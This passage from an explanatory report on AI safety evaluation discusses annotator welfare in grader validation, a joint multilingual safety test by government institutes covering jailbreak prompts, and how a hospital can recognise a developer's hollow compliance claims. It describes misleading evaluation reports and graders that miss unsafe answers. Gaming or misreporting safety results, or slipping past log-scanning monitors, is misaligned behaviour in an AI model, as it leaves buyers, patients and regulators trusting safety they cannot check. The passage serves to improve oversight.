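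The gap is defensible. People who write about measurement know statistics, employment law already deals with working conditions, and a technical standard that tried to cover both measurement and working conditions might do both badly. But these documents also create some of the work. The Network wants humans to validate every model grader and any LLM-based scanners used to search the logs for misbehaviour. It mentions human time as a cost to control.

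The demand can grow quickly. Suppose a developer checks its grader on 100 unsafe answers in each of ten languages and has two people label each answer. That requires 2,000 readings of unsafe answers, or 12,000 a year if the developer repeats the check for six versions. A diligent developer would therefore expose people to severe material more often than a careless one would, and no document in the table would require it to limit their hours or let them refuse the work.

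A standard could narrow the gap without becoming a labour code by requiring each evaluation report to state how many people read severe material, how much they read, who employed them and whether they could refuse without losing pay. Developers would need to collect these figures anyway to keep to a daily limit. Reporting alone wouldn't make the work safe, but it would let buyers and regulators see when a developer had paid people with no protection to do its validation.

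### When several institutes run the same test

Evaluators can get results that are hard to compare even when they use a common method. Members of the Network found this when they jointly tested two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute led the exercise, and institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and both people and model graders judged the answers.

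*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the participants' account, reports that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The graders' reliability also varied, so part of any gap between two languages may come from the grader rather than the model. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe answers in each. If the grader catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, it will report unsafe rates of 7.6% for English and 5.9% for Telugu, and Telugu will look safer only because the grader misses more of its unsafe answers.

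The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more testing of the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for human annotators. Without clear guidelines, annotators in two countries may read "harmful" differently, and then their labels can't show which grader is right. For the fasting test, the nurse in Jakarta and a nurse in London should label some of the same answers and settle their disagreements before anyone compares Indonesian with English.

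The exercise covered two models and mostly single kinds of request, so it can't show how large the differences are for current chatbots. But the institutes learned about the translations and the annotators by doing the work, which shows why they should run joint tests before they write common rules. Network members now plan further guidance with more attention to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools), where the set-up can vary even more.

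### Recognising compliance in name only

Suppose the rival developer sends the hospital this paragraph:

"We evaluated medical safety on an established benchmark, following international best practice. A model grader, validated against human judgement on a representative sample, found a failure rate of 0% (standard error 0%). An independent third party reviewed our evaluation process."

Every sentence could be true, and the hospital would still know almost nothing about whether the chatbot is safe for a patient who fasts.

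"Medical safety" is not defined, so the developer could have tested whether the chatbot knows the names of drugs. No version or subset is given for the benchmark, and a familiar name is not enough to identify the test. GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, was its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, in one firm's set-up. "International best practice" may mean a document that excludes this kind of test. The grader's sample may have contained no unsafe answers. The standard error is zero only because the formula doesn't work when there are no failures. The third party reviewed the process but may not have run any prompts.

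The hospital can find this out without a statistician. It can ask for the dates of the test plan and the first run. If the plan came later, the developer may have chosen its goal to fit the result. The hospital can also ask how many unsafe answers the grader's validation included and how many the grader caught, whether the version the developer tested is the one patients will use, and what the outside evaluator wanted to do but couldn't. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. The rival should be able to say which of these its reviewer did.

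The hospital can also make two requests that are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. It can pick one number from the report and ask the developer to reproduce it from the logs while someone watches, and it can ask what the developer changed because of a test result. A developer that has run dozens of evaluations and never delayed a release, rewritten a safeguard or dropped a feature may have an exceptionally safe product, but more likely the results didn't affect its decisions.
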